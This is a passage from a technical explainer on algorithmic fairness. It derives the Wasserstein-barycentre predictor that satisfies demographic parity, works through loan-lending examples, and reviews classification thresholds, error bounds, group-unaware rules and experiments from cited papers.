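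When the number of loans is not fixed, Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum rates instead of equal ones. The lender could accept at least 38.2% of every group and leave group A at 50%. It would then make about 465 loans, and nobody who would otherwise get a loan would lose it. The selection rates would still differ, and the lender would expect to lose money on many of the additional loans.

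A strict egalitarian might reply that equality has some value in itself, even when it benefits nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider such justifications, but conclude that they rarely succeed in practice and that machine learning researchers do not do the analysis needed to support them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints from non-comparative ones. Someone denied a loan because of levelling down may have no complaint about their treatment compared with other groups, but can still object to losing the loan for no good reason.

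### Whether a fair predictor has to satisfy parity

Hedden argues that parity is not a necessary condition of fairness, even when base rates are equal. He imagines people who each receive a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. They go at random into one of two rooms, and an algorithm predicts heads for everyone whose coin is marked above 50%.

| | People and their chance of heads | Expected heads | Share predicted heads |
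|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 12 with 75%, 8 with 12.5% | 10 of 20 | 60% |
| Room B | 10 with 60%, 10 with 40% | 10 of 20 | 50% |

The algorithm seems perfectly fair because it uses the only relevant information, ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions. Yet it violates parity, equalised odds and every other criterion on Hedden's list of eleven except calibration within groups. He concludes that violating any criterion on the list other than calibration within groups may be evidence of unfairness but is not itself unfair.

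The average score is 50% in both rooms, so the example satisfies mean parity, as calibrated scores always do when base rates are equal. Mean parity is still not a necessary condition, because even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ.

A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that Hedden's algorithm needs only the coin of the person it is making a prediction about. Most machine learning predicts what someone will do from data about other people, which raises moral questions that don't arise with the coins. The reply therefore calls Hedden's argument inconclusive for most real systems. Hedden accepts that rooms are unlike races or genders, which have a history of oppression and influence people's lives. But one fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not always necessary for fairness.

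The argument weakens the case for parity less than it may seem to. Someone can want parity because particular records are distorted, or because a particular difference is unjust, without claiming that every fair predictor satisfies it. Hedden also distinguishes predictions from decisions. He suggests that when a fair prediction leads to unjust results, it may be better to change the social conditions behind it or to change how people act on it, for example by using different thresholds for different groups.

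Hedden compares this to charging drivers for entering a crowded city, which can be hard on poor people. A government could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes. He admits that such separate remedies are sometimes politically impossible, and that an algorithm's designers often have no power over them. In some of these cases, he thinks there is good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm.

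Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that debates about whether algorithms can be fair miss the point. He thinks the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people, so assessing harm means examining the organisations and politics around the algorithms. The lending model partly supports this view, since the same acceptance rate of 38.2% raised or lowered group B's average credit depending on the penalty for default.

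## The most accurate regression predictor under demographic parity

Many predictors satisfy demographic parity. To get the one with the smallest mean squared error, a designer who may use the sensitive attribute as an input finds each person's rank within their own group, looks up the score at that rank in every group, and averages those scores, weighting each group by its share of the population.

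*Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) and *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) proved this independently within weeks of each other.

### Deriving the predictor

Let R* be the best predictor without any constraint, which gives each person the average outcome among people with the same features and group:

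R*(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a].

Suppose the lender's scores in the loan example are predictions of this kind. The task is to find the R that minimises E[(Y − R)²] among predictors that are independent of A.

The outcome Y drops out of the problem straight away. For any predictor R that uses only the features and the group,

E[(Y − R)²] = E[(Y − R*)²] + E[(R* − R)²].

To see why, we can write Y − R as (Y − R*) + (R* − R) and square it. Among people with the same features and group, R* − R is fixed and Y − R* averages zero, so the cross term also averages zero. The expected squared error is therefore E[(Y − R*)²] + E[(R* − R)²]. No predictor can avoid the first term, so minimising squared error means keeping R as close as possible to R* in mean square.

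Parity requires R to have the same distribution in every group. Suppose for now that this distribution is fixed. Then we only have to decide who in each group gets which score.

The total squared change is smallest when people keep their order. Suppose two members of a group have scores of 40 and 60, and their new scores must be 50 and 70. Keeping the order changes each score by 10, for a total squared change of 200. Giving the 70 to the person who had 40 makes the total 900 + 100 = 1,000. In general, if the old scores are x < x′ and the new ones are r < r′, reversing the order adds 2(x′ − x)(r′ − r) to the total, which is positive. Undoing a reversal therefore reduces the total, so the person at rank u should get the new score at rank u.

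With this matching, the mean squared change within a group is the squared W2 distance between its old and new distributions:

W2² = ∫ (Q_g(u) − Q(u))² du,

where Q_g is the group's quantile function, Q is the common one, and the integral runs over ranks from 0 to 1.

It remains to choose Q. If w_g is group g's share of the population, the quantity to minimise is

∫ Σ_g w_g (Q_g(u) − Q(u))² du.

Each rank has its own term, so Q(u) can be chosen separately for each rank. The weighted sum of squared distances to several numbers is smallest at their weighted average, so the best choice is Q(u) = Σ_g w_g Q_g(u). No Q_g falls as u rises, so this average doesn't either, and it is a valid quantile function. Its distribution is the Wasserstein barycentre of the group distributions, which is the equivalent of a centre of mass for distributions.

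Putting the steps together gives

R_fair(x, a) = Σ_g w_g Q_g(u),  where u = F_a(R*(x, a)).

From the inside out, the formula starts with R*, the most accurate prediction, and F_a converts it into a rank within the person's own group. Each Q_g converts that rank back into a score on group g's scale, and the fair score is the weighted average of the results. Parity holds because ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, and people with the same rank get the same fair score. The ranks are spread evenly only if scores have no ties, and many real models produce ties.

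### Fair scores in the loan example

Group A's quantile function is 60 + 12z and group B's is 50 + 8z. Averaging them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 57 + 10.8z, so the common distribution is normal with mean 57 and standard deviation 10.8. One standard deviation above the mean, at the 84th percentile, members of group A score 72 and members of group B score 58. Both get a fair score of 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 58 = 67.8.

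| Rank within the group | Score in group A | Score in group B | Fair score | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.6 | 39.7 | 43.2 | −1.5 | +3.4 |
| 50% | 60.0 | 50.0 | 57.0 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| 84% | 72.0 | 58.0 | 67.8 | −4.2 | +9.8 |
| 90% | 75.4 | 60.3 | 70.8 | −4.5 | +10.6 |

Group B's scores move 70% of the way towards group A's, and group A's move 30% of the way towards group B's. The smaller group always moves further, because changing the scores of fewer people adds less to the total error.

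With a threshold of about 60.2 on the fair scores, the lender accepts the same 38.2% of each group as it would with separate thresholds of 63.6 and 52.4 on the original scores.

### The loss of accuracy

With two groups, the squared error that parity adds is

w_A w_B × W2²(A, B).

At each rank, group A's score moves a fraction w_B of the distance between the two groups' scores, and group B's score moves a fraction w_A. The weighted sum of the squared moves is the squared distance times w_A w_B² + w_B w_A², which equals w_A w_B because w_A + w_B = 1.

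For two normal distributions, the squared W2 distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. The added error in the loan example is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 × (10² + 4²) = 24.4, of which 21.0 comes from the different means and 3.4 from the different spreads. A lender who wanted only mean parity could subtract 3 points from every score in group A and add 7 to every score in group B, which would increase the error by 21.0.

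Other predictors that satisfy parity add more error:

| Rule | Added squared error |
|---|---|
| Weighted average of the two groups' scores at the same rank | 24.4 |
| Unweighted average of the two groups' scores at the same rank | 29.0 |
| Group A's score at the same rank | 34.8 |
| Weighted average, but shuffled at random within group B | 76.2 |
| Group B's score at the same rank | 81.2 |
| A score of 57 for everyone | 141.0 |

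Parity raises the mean squared error by 24.4, which is about 17% of the 141-point reduction that the original scores achieve relative to giving everyone a score of 57. The increase is only 1% of the original scores' total mean squared error, which is about 2,310 if repayment counts as 100 and default as 0. But the first comparison is fairer, because most of that total is uncertainty about individuals that the lender's information cannot remove.

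### What a fair score of 67.8 means

Among people with a fair score of 67.8, the expected repayment rate is 72% in group A and 58% in group B, so the score is 4.2 points too low for those in group A and 9.8 points too high for those in group B. The score is no longer calibrated within groups, which is unavoidable under demographic parity when base rates differ.

The fair score is still calibrated for the population as a whole. Group A makes up 70% of the people at every fair score, so the average repayment rate among those with 67.8 is 0.7 × 72% + 0.3 × 58% = 67.8%. Each fair score is the average outcome of the people who hold the same rank within their own groups. Someone who knows a person's group can reverse the calculation and recover the original 72 or 58.

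The average score stays at 57. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, stress this property because an insurer's premiums have to cover its expected claims. Chzhen and colleagues describe a matched pair of job candidates, one from each group, and calculate how much more the fair salaries cost than the market salaries. If the scores in the loan example were salaries in thousands of dollars, a pair earning 72 and 58 would cost 130 before the adjustment and 135.6 after it. But the total payroll would stay the same, because group A, whose salaries fall, has 70 people for every 30 in group B.

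The predictor preserves the order of the original predictions within each group. If those predictions are good, the applicants most likely to repay stay at the top of their group, which answers the objection that parity lets a decision-maker pick the wrong members of a group.

The fair predictor does not preserve the order of applicants from different groups. An applicant from group A with a score of 60 is at that group's median and gets a fair score of 57. An applicant from group B with the same score is at the 89th percentile of group B and gets a fair score of 70.5. The lender expects both to repay with the same probability but gives them scores 13.5 points apart because they belong to different groups.

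The formula also minimises error against the recorded outcomes, which may be the wrong target. In the earlier example of biased performance ratings, the correct score for everyone was group A's score at their rank. The weighted average adds less error relative to the biased ratings, but it gives everyone at the 84th percentile of their group 67.8 when they deserve 72. It therefore suits someone who trusts the records and wants parity with as little loss of accuracy as possible, but someone who wants parity because the records are distorted has little reason to choose it.

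### Computing fair scores from data

A real designer does not know R* or the group distributions and has to estimate them. Chzhen and colleagues do this by post-processing, which means adjusting the output of a model after training it:

1. Train any regression model on data with recorded outcomes.
2. Use it to score a second set of people, whose outcomes are not needed, and add a tiny random number to each score.
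3. Split each group's scores into two halves and sort both. One half is for finding ranks, and the other is for looking up scores.
4. Score a new person, add a tiny random number, and find the person's rank in the first half of their own group.
5. Look up the score at that rank in the second half of every group, and average these scores using the groups' shares of the population.

Suppose each half contains 1,000 scores from group A and 400 from group B. A new applicant from group B with a score of 58 scores higher than about 336 of the 400 group B members in the first half, or 84%. In the second half, the 84th percentile is about 72 for group A and 58 for group B, so the fair score is about 67.8.

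The second set needs no outcomes, so a lender can include applicants it rejected. Sorting happens only once, and each new prediction then takes a quick search.

The random numbers break ties. Models built from decision trees often give many people the same score, and no fixed rule could spread those people over the range of scores that parity requires. Chzhen and colleagues recommend noise of about 0.00001, which hardly changes the original score but can visibly change the fair one. Suppose the middle fifth of group B all scored exactly 50. The noise would decide their ranks between 40% and 60%, and their fair scores would range from 54.9 to 59.1. Two people in the same group with identical features could be about 4 points apart by chance. Le Gouic and colleagues show that when scores have ties, the best solution includes some randomisation of this kind.

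Their own algorithm instead ranks the people awaiting a prediction together with everyone else. This suits a college that scores a whole year's applicants at once, but it does not directly provide a score for someone who applies later.

### Guarantees for parity and for accuracy

The parity guarantee from Chzhen and colleagues holds for any population and any base model, however inaccurate. If the smaller of two groups has N people in the second set, the expected Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the groups' fair scores is at most 6 / √(N + 1). This bound is loose, since with 1,000 people in each group it is 0.19, while the typical distance would be about 0.05. The bound reaches 0.05 when the smaller group has about 14,400 people.

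The paper also proves a much smaller bound, 2 / (N + 2), which drops to zero when the groups have equal numbers in the second set. This bound applies to selection rates averaged over all the data sets that the designer might have drawn, so opposite gaps in different data sets can cancel out. A lender has only one data set, so the larger bound is more relevant.

Chzhen and colleagues bound accuracy separately, using the average distance between the estimated fair score and the ideal one. This bound depends on the largest of three errors: those in the base model, the estimated group distributions and the estimated group shares. With enough people in the second set, the base model's error is the largest. The proof assumes that the density of scores in each group stays above some positive minimum. Chzhen and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, and it rules out bell curves like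 those in the loan example.

Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, asks whether a different approach could learn the fair predictor from less data. The answer depends on the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any learning method can guarantee. Fukuchi proves that the minimax error for fair regression is at least that of ordinary regression in one group, and at most a constant times the sum of the ordinary errors and a term for learning how to match ranks. If the matching term shrinks at least as fast as the ordinary error, post-processing an optimal ordinary regression learns the fair predictor at the best possible rate.

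The result requires that rank matching neither stretches nor compresses scores too much, and that the designer has no prior knowledge of how the groups differ. It measures distance from the best fair predictor, so it doesn't include the accuracy lost to parity. In the loan example, parity would still add 24.4 to the lender's squared error even with unlimited data.

### Experiments on crime rates and grades

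Chzhen and colleagues tested their method on five datasets. They trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest, and repeated this with 30 random splits. Their base models were linear regression, a nonlinear kernel method and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The table shows the random forest results, with the mean squared error first and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance second. The middle column gives the results of the grid-based method of Agarwal and colleagues.

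| Prediction and sensitive attribute | Ordinary forest | Agarwal and colleagues | Barycentre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities, by racial makeup | 0.020, 0.45 | 0.029, 0.13 | 0.033, 0.08 |
| Law students' grades, by race | 0.046, 0.11 | 0.050, 0.04 | 0.064, 0.02 |
| Young Americans' grades, by race | 0.055, 0.55 | 0.065, 0.07 | 0.070, 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils' grades, by gender | 3.59, 0.45 | 3.87, 0.07 | 4.18, 0.02 |
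| University students' grades, by gender | 1.31, 0.10 | 1.40, 0.02 | 1.49, 0.01 |

The barycentre method had the smallest disparity and the largest error on all five datasets. Chzhen and colleagues report that, compared with the method of Agarwal and colleagues, it lost about 12% in accuracy on average and reduced disparity by about 53%. These percentages are hard to weigh against each other. On the university data, the barycentre method halved the disparity from 0.02 to 0.01, but its error was 6% larger, a trade-off few people would accept.

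For the crime data, the theorem lets us check roughly whether the extra error was avoidable. The two groups of communities were nearly equal in size, with average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Equalising the average predictions must therefore add about 0.25 × 0.22² = 0.012 to the squared error of the best possible predictor. The observed increase was 0.013, so nearly all of it seems to have been unavoidable under parity. The method of Agarwal and colleagues added only 0.009 because it removed less of the disparity.

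The law school result is harder to explain. The ordinary forest's disparity was only 0.11, yet removing most of it raised the error by 39%. The increase was 27% for the young Americans' grades, where the disparity was five times as large. A small Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance does not guarantee a small W2 distance, but some of the 39% increase may come from estimation error.

The disparity figures are also hard to interpret because the test sets are small. A test set from the crime data contains about 600 communities, so chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.07 even under exact parity. The reported 0.08 is therefore little evidence of any remaining disparity. For the Portuguese pupils, a test set contains only about 195 people, and chance would produce about 0.12. The reported 0.02 is too small for an ordinary measurement on new people. This may be because the test pupils were themselves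 used to set the ranks, as in the algorithm of Le Gouic and colleagues. If so, the figure shows that the method can equalise scores within a known batch, but not how well it works for later applicants.

*OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) used the same crime data with a stronger base model, gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The paper compared barycentre post-processing with its own method, which penalises the squared W2 distance between groups during training. On a scale from 0 to 100, the ordinary model had a mean absolute error of 9.0 and a W2 distance of 30.1.

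| Method | Mean absolute error | W2 distance | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient boosting | 9.0 | 30.1 | 0.67 |
| Barycentre post-processing | 14.0 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| Penalty during training | 13.3 | 1.4 | 0.10 |

Shilova and colleagues argue that post-processing is generally worse than changing the model during training, because it has to work with whatever the finished model has learned. This is compatible with the theorem, which is about adjusting the ideal predictor, because a model trained on limited data is not ideal. The difference in error here is also small compared with its variation between test sets, which had a standard deviation of about 1 point. The comparison also uses absolute error, for which the barycentre is not generally the best choice. The clearer advantage of the training penalty is that it does not need the sensitive attribute to make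 a prediction.

The choice of base model can greatly affect an individual's fair prediction. Charpentier and colleagues applied the barycentre to the predicted chance of a motor insurance claim, using records on 12,437 drivers. About 8.9% of men and 8.2% of women made a claim in a year, so equalising the predictions generally raised them for women. For a woman with an initial prediction of 10%, the fair prediction was 10.4% with logistic regression and 12.8% with a random forest. For a man with the same initial prediction, it was 9.8% with logistic regression and 8.9% with a random forest. The two models' predictions are distributed differently, so the same initial prediction can have a different rank within its group and a different counterpart in the other group.

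### Losses other than squared error

Squared error is the natural choice for predicting averages, but a designer may instead want to predict a high quantile or limit the influence of extreme outcomes. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to many other losses. The best fair predictor still depends only on a person's rank within their group, and only the function from ranks to scores changes.

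Let C(x, q) be the expected loss from predicting q for someone whose unconstrained prediction is x. The best common score at rank u is the q that minimises

Σ_g w_g C(Q_g(u), q).

For squared error this is the weighted average again.

The result needs two main assumptions. First, the unconstrained prediction must contain everything that the features and group reveal about the outcome, as it does when the outcome is the prediction plus noise unrelated to the features and group. Second, the loss must satisfy ∂²C/∂x∂q < 0, meaning that raising q is more worthwhile for people with higher unconstrained predictions. This ensures that keeping people in order is still best. Squared error satisfies the condition because its derivative is −2.

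The best score depends on the loss:

- For a yes/no outcome and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training models that predict probabilities, it is the same weighted average as for squared error. The fair score of 67.8 in the loan example is therefore best by both measures.
- For counts, such as the number of hospital visits, with the usual Poisson loss, it is the weighted average of the expected counts. If the model works with logarithms, the designer has to convert them to counts before averaging.
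- For absolute error, it is the median outcome of everyone at that rank, which generally has no simple formula.

Absolute error can heavily favour the larger group. Suppose the numbers in the loan example are predicted exam marks, and actual marks are normally distributed around the predictions. At the 84th percentile, 70% of students have a predicted mark of 72 and 30% have a predicted mark of 58. The median actual mark is 67.9 if the standard deviation around the predictions is 20, 69.2 if it is 5, and 71.4 if it is 1. As predictions become more precise, the best fair score approaches group A's score of 72, so almost all of the change is to group B's scores. Under squared error, the best fair score is the weighted average, 67.8, whatever the standard deviation.

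For some losses, the designer cannot calculate C without knowing the full distribution of outcomes. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem with a two-step method. They first train a separate predictor for each group and convert its predictions to ranks. They then pool the groups and fit a single non-decreasing function from ranks to outcomes, using the designer's chosen loss. Any such function gives the groups equal distributions of predictions, so the second step needs no fairness constraint. It does need recorded outcomes, unlike the method of Chzhen and colleagues.

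This generality slows the guaranteed rate of learning. Under the paper's weakest smoothness assumption, the part of the error that depends on the second sample shrinks at least as fast as n^(−5/14), where n is the sample size. At that rate, halving this part of the error takes about seven times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

Feng and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

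- They predicted the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of violent crime in 1,994 US communities, divided into four groups by predominant race. The loss for the 75th percentile penalises a prediction that is too low three times as heavily as one that is too high. Over 100 random splits, their method had a lower loss than an earlier one that moves ordinary quantile predictions as little as possible in squared distance, while keeping disparity low.
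- They predicted how many daily activities people needed help with, using survey data on 12,766 people and marital status as the sensitive attribute. Compared with ordinary Poisson regression, their method reduced disparity at a modest cost in accuracy.
- They simulated data with frequent extreme outcomes and used the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. The groups differed by either 1 or 5 points on average. The method greatly reduced disparity in both cases, but lost noticeably more accuracy in the second.

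The third result fits the squared-error formula. If two equally sized groups have scores that differ only by a constant, demographic parity increases the squared error by a quarter of the squared difference, which is 0.25 for a difference of 1 and 6.25 for a difference of 5.

The crime result is the most informative of the three because it compares two methods designed to achieve parity. The earlier method is at a disadvantage in this test because it minimises squared distance from the ordinary predictions instead of the loss used in the test. It also estimates a separate quantile function for each group, which is unreliable when a group is small, whereas Feng and colleagues estimate one function from all groups' data together. In all three tests they used the same data for both steps, although their proofs assume separate samples.

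For losses such as absolute error, the theory does not yet cover outcomes whose average and spread both vary with a person's features. Two students might have the same predicted mark, for example, but one might be much less consistent than the other. A single number then can't contain everything the features reveal about the outcome, and ranking people by it may not give the best fair predictor. This does not matter for squared error, because the original theorem requires only the average.

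## Classification under demographic parity, with and without access to the sensitive attribute

For a yes/no decision, the best rule that satisfies demographic parity accepts the same top share of every group. This usually requires a different threshold for each group, so the decision-maker has to know each person's group. A rule that is not allowed to use the sensitive attribute has to estimate it from the other features. This makes the decisions less accurate and can cause the rule to reject a stronger candidate and accept a weaker one from the same group.

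### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose the lender in the loan example gains 40 from each repaid loan and loses 60 on each default. A loan to someone with a score of r then earns r − 60 on average, so without a parity requirement the lender would accept everyone who scores above 60.

Under parity, the lender must accept the same share q of both groups. Whatever q is, it earns the most by accepting the highest scores in each group, because replacing an accepted applicant with a lower-scoring one from the same group reduces profit and leaves the selection rates unchanged. It only remains to choose q. If w_g is group g's share of the applicants and Q_g its quantile function, the average profit per applicant is

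V(q) = Σ_g w_g ∫ (Q_g(u) − 60) du,

where the integral runs over ranks from 1 − q to 1. Raising q slightly adds the people at rank 1 − q, so

dV/dq = Σ_g w_g Q_g(1 − q) − 60.

Group g's threshold is Q_g(1 − q), the lowest score accepted in that group. Profit is highest when its derivative is zero, so the average of the group thresholds, weighted by group size, must be 60.

In the loan example, this means 0.7 × (60 + 12z) + 0.3 × (50 + 8z) = 60, which gives z = 0.278. The thresholds are 63.3 for group A and 52.2 for group B, and the lender accepts 39.1% of each group. If the lender raised the acceptance rate in both groups by one percentage point, it would make seven more loans in group A, each earning about 3.3, and three more in group B, each losing about 7.8, so the gain and the loss would cancel.

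| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 63.3 | 52.2 |
| Accepted, out of all applicants | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Accepted, out of those who would repay | 46.7% | 45.2% |
| Accepted, out of those who would default | 27.5% | 32.9% |
| Repaid, out of those accepted | 71.8% | 57.9% |

With a single threshold of 60, people who would repay had a 58.0% chance of a loan in group A and a 13.5% chance in group B. Demographic parity makes these two rates almost equal, so in this population it also comes close to equalised odds. The remaining difference among defaulters now favours group B.

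The earlier parity rule kept the number of loans at 382. The new rule raises it to about 391 but increases profit by less than 0.1%.

Group thresholds are also the best rule in some related problems. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows this when the number of acceptances is fixed, and when the constraint limits the difference or ratio between selection rates. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) covers the case where many people have exactly the threshold score, and the rule may have to choose among them at random.

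Equalised odds is harder to achieve by adjusting thresholds than demographic parity, because one threshold per group is enough to reach any selection rate, but equalised odds requires two rates to match at once. A common solution gives each group two thresholds and decides at random for people who score between them. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, give a lending example in which white applicants with credit scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance. Parity with one threshold per group still has a sharp cut-off, but it never gives a lower-scoring member of a group a better chance than a higher-scoring one.

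### Thresholding the fair regression score gives the same decisions

The most accurate regression predictor under parity gives everyone at rank u the score Σ_g w_g Q_g(u), the same weighted average that appears in the condition for the best thresholds. In the loan example, the fair score is 57 + 10.8z, which reaches 60 at z = 0.278. Accepting everyone with a fair score of at least 60 therefore selects the same people as thresholds of 63.3 and 52.2 on the original scores.

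As textbooks show, the best classifier without a fairness constraint applies a threshold to the best regression predictor. Under demographic parity, the best fair classifier likewise applies a threshold to the best fair regression predictor. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) proved this in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* for any number of groups, assuming that each group's scores have a continuous distribution without gaps.

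Requiring strong demographic parity, meaning parity at every threshold, need not make a classifier perform worse than requiring parity at one threshold. A lender that cares only about equal acceptance rates at its current threshold can use the fair score without losing extra profit, because that score already gives the best decisions that satisfy parity there. If the lender's costs change, it can move the threshold.

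The result also covers other ways of judging a classifier. One is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of accepted people whose outcome is positive, and the share of people with a positive outcome whom the rule accepts. Gaucher and colleagues prove that the best threshold θ on the fair score R_fair solves

E[max(R_fair − θ, 0)] = P(Y = 1) × θ,

with scores written as probabilities. In the loan example θ is about 0.36, so the rule that maximises F1 accepts 97% of each group. A lender would probably go bankrupt following it, but the example shows that a different objective can change the threshold a great deal without changing the score.

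The fair score also gives the exact cost of parity in accuracy. If accepting a defaulter and rejecting a repayer count as equally bad, the best threshold is 50, and parity raises the error rate by

E|R − 0.5| − E|R_fair − 0.5|.

In the loan example, the increase is 0.108 − 0.104, or about 0.45 percentage points, which raises the error rate from 39.2% to 39.6%. Gaucher and colleagues also show that the increase is at most the average absolute change in people's scores. That limit is 4.2 percentage points here, about nine times the actual increase, because most people's scores change without crossing the threshold.

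### Error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, give a lower limit on errors that holds for every classifier satisfying parity, whatever its features or training method:

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ |p_a − p_b|,

where p_a and p_b are the base rates. The proof has three steps.

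1. In any group, the difference between the base rate and the selection rate is at most the error rate. If 60% of a group would repay and the lender accepts 45%, it must have turned down at least 15% of the group wrongly.
2. Under parity, both groups have the same selection rate s. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |p_a − s| + |p_b − s|.
3. The distance from p_a to s plus the distance from s to p_b is at least the distance from p_a to p_b.

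Under demographic parity, at least one of two groups has an error rate of at least half the difference in their base rates. With base rates of 70% and 30%, one group must have an error rate of at least 20%, even if the decision-maker can predict every outcome perfectly. If the selection rates may differ by up to ε, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least |p_a − p_b| − ε, where p_a and p_b are the base rates.

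The limit is of little use in the loan example, where the base rates differ by 10 percentage points but the two groups' error rates add up to about 82 points under the parity rule that makes the fewest errors. They already add up to 81 points without parity, because the score does not predict repayment well. The limit matters when predictions are very accurate, since parity then causes most of the remaining errors.

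A lender who knew exactly who would repay could reach the limit by accepting the same share of each group, anywhere from 50% to 60%. The choice of share determines how the errors are split between the groups. At 60%, the lender makes no mistakes in group A, but 10% of group B receive loans and default. At 50%, it makes no mistakes in group B, but turns down 10% of group A who would have repaid. Because group A is larger, the overall error rate is 3% at the 60% share and 7% at the 50% share. A lender minimising total errors would therefore put all of them in the smaller group. Zhao and Gordon likewise warn that the overall error rate can be low while the minority group has a high one.

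Xian, Yin and Zhao (2023), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Postprocessing*, replace the lower limit with the exact minimum. A classifier in effect moves each person's score, written as a probability, to either 0 or 1, and parity requires the same share of each group to end at 1. Moving a score from 0.7 to 1 covers a distance of 0.3, which is the chance that accepting this person is a mistake. The smallest possible average distance is therefore the lowest error rate that parity allows, which in the loan example is the 39.6% found above. If every outcome is perfectly predictable, all scores start at 0 or 1, and the minimum depends only on the base rates and group sizes.

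### Rules that cannot use the attribute

Group thresholds require the decision-maker to know each applicant's group. The law may forbid this, or the information may be missing. Deleting the attribute does not produce parity, as an example with two districts shows.

Suppose two groups of equal size live in a northern and a southern district. Group one makes up 80% of the north and 20% of the south. Scores are spread evenly from 50 to 90 in the north and from 30 to 70 in the south, and within each district the two groups have the same score distribution. A lender who doesn't know anyone's group and accepts everyone above 60 accepts 75% of the north and 25% of the south. The lender therefore accepts 65% of group one and 35% of group two.

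If N and S are the shares accepted in the north and south, group one's acceptance rate is 0.8N + 0.2S and group two's is 0.2N + 0.8S. These are equal only if N = S, so the lender must accept the same share of each district to satisfy demographic parity. Its best rule accepts half of each, with a threshold of 70 in the north and 50 in the south.

The general rule comes from a similar calculation. Let m(x) be the expected outcome of someone with features x, π(x) the probability that this person belongs to group A, and t the break-even score. The selection-rate gap is

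E[ D × (π(X) − w_a) ] / (w_a w_b),

since accepting someone widens the gap in group A's favour if their features are more common in group A, and narrows it otherwise. The lender wants to maximise E[D × (m(X) − t)] while keeping the gap at zero. Attaching a price c to each unit of π(X) − w_a turns this into a separate choice for each applicant. The lender accepts when

m(x) ≥ t + c × (π(x) − w_a),

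with c chosen so that the acceptance rates are equal.

The threshold depends on how likely an applicant is to belong to each group. In the district example c is 33.3, so the threshold in the north is 60 + 33.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 70. The threshold stays at t for someone whose features are equally common in both groups. If the features reveal everyone's group, π(x) is always 0 or 1 and the formula gives the group thresholds again. In the loan example c would be 11.1, and the thresholds would be 63.3 and 52.2.

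Gaucher and colleagues derived this form of the best unaware classifier, including a version for more than two groups. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) extended the analysis to regression with two groups. The best unaware score under parity also depends only on the expected outcome and on how strongly the features indicate one group rather than the other. Unlike the aware score, it has no explicit formula.

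Guessing each person's group and then applying the best aware rule can violate parity. In the district example, a lender who knew everyone's group would use thresholds of 66 for group one and 54 for group two. If the lender instead assumed that everyone in the north belonged to group one and everyone in the south to group two, these thresholds would accept 60% of the north and 40% of the south, which is 56% of group one and 44% of group two. To reach parity despite the wrong guesses, the thresholds for the two districts have to be further apart.

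Parity therefore reduces profit more under the unaware rule. If the profit on a loan is the applicant's score minus 60, the aware rule keeps 93% of the profit available without parity, while the unaware rule keeps 80%. Lipton and colleagues prove that an unaware rule can never be more accurate than the best aware rule with the same selection rates, because the best aware rule accepts the most promising people in each group.

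### Stronger candidates lose to weaker ones from the same group

Two members of group two apply for a loan. The one in the north has a 68% chance of repaying, and the one in the south has a 52% chance. The unaware rule rejects the northern applicant and accepts the southern one. If the lender's purpose is to help group two, the rule has helped the wrong person, because it treated the northern applicant like everyone else in the north. It also helps members of group one who live in the south, whom the lender did not intend to help.

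Divol and Gaucher prove that this problem is general. If every combination of features occurs in both groups and the ordinary predictions violate parity, no unaware score can both satisfy parity and rank the members of each group strictly by expected outcome.

The loan example shows why. A score of 58 is at the 43rd percentile of group A and the 84th percentile of group B. A new score that kept everyone in order within each group would leave people with 58 at those same percentiles. Under parity, both groups have the same distribution of new scores, so the two percentiles correspond to different scores. An aware predictor can give different scores to the two groups, but an unaware predictor has to give everyone with the same features the same score.

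A constant score reverses no one's order because it gives everyone the same value. A yes/no rule has more ways to avoid reversals, because it can satisfy parity by only adding acceptances or only removing them. Divol and Gaucher show that if the best unaware rule does both, some people within each group lose their acceptance while others with lower expected outcomes gain it.

The theorem applies to any unaware score that satisfies parity exactly, however it was trained. This qualifies the main advantage of Shilova and colleagues' training penalty, which is that prediction does not require the attribute. A designer who does not ask people for their group has to accept that some members of each group will lose their place in the order.

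### Experiments with group-blind methods

Lipton and colleagues found the problem in experiments before these proofs existed. They studied what they call disparate learning processes, which use the sensitive attribute during training but not when making predictions. They tested one such method, by Zafar and colleagues, which limits the correlation between the attribute and the predictions.

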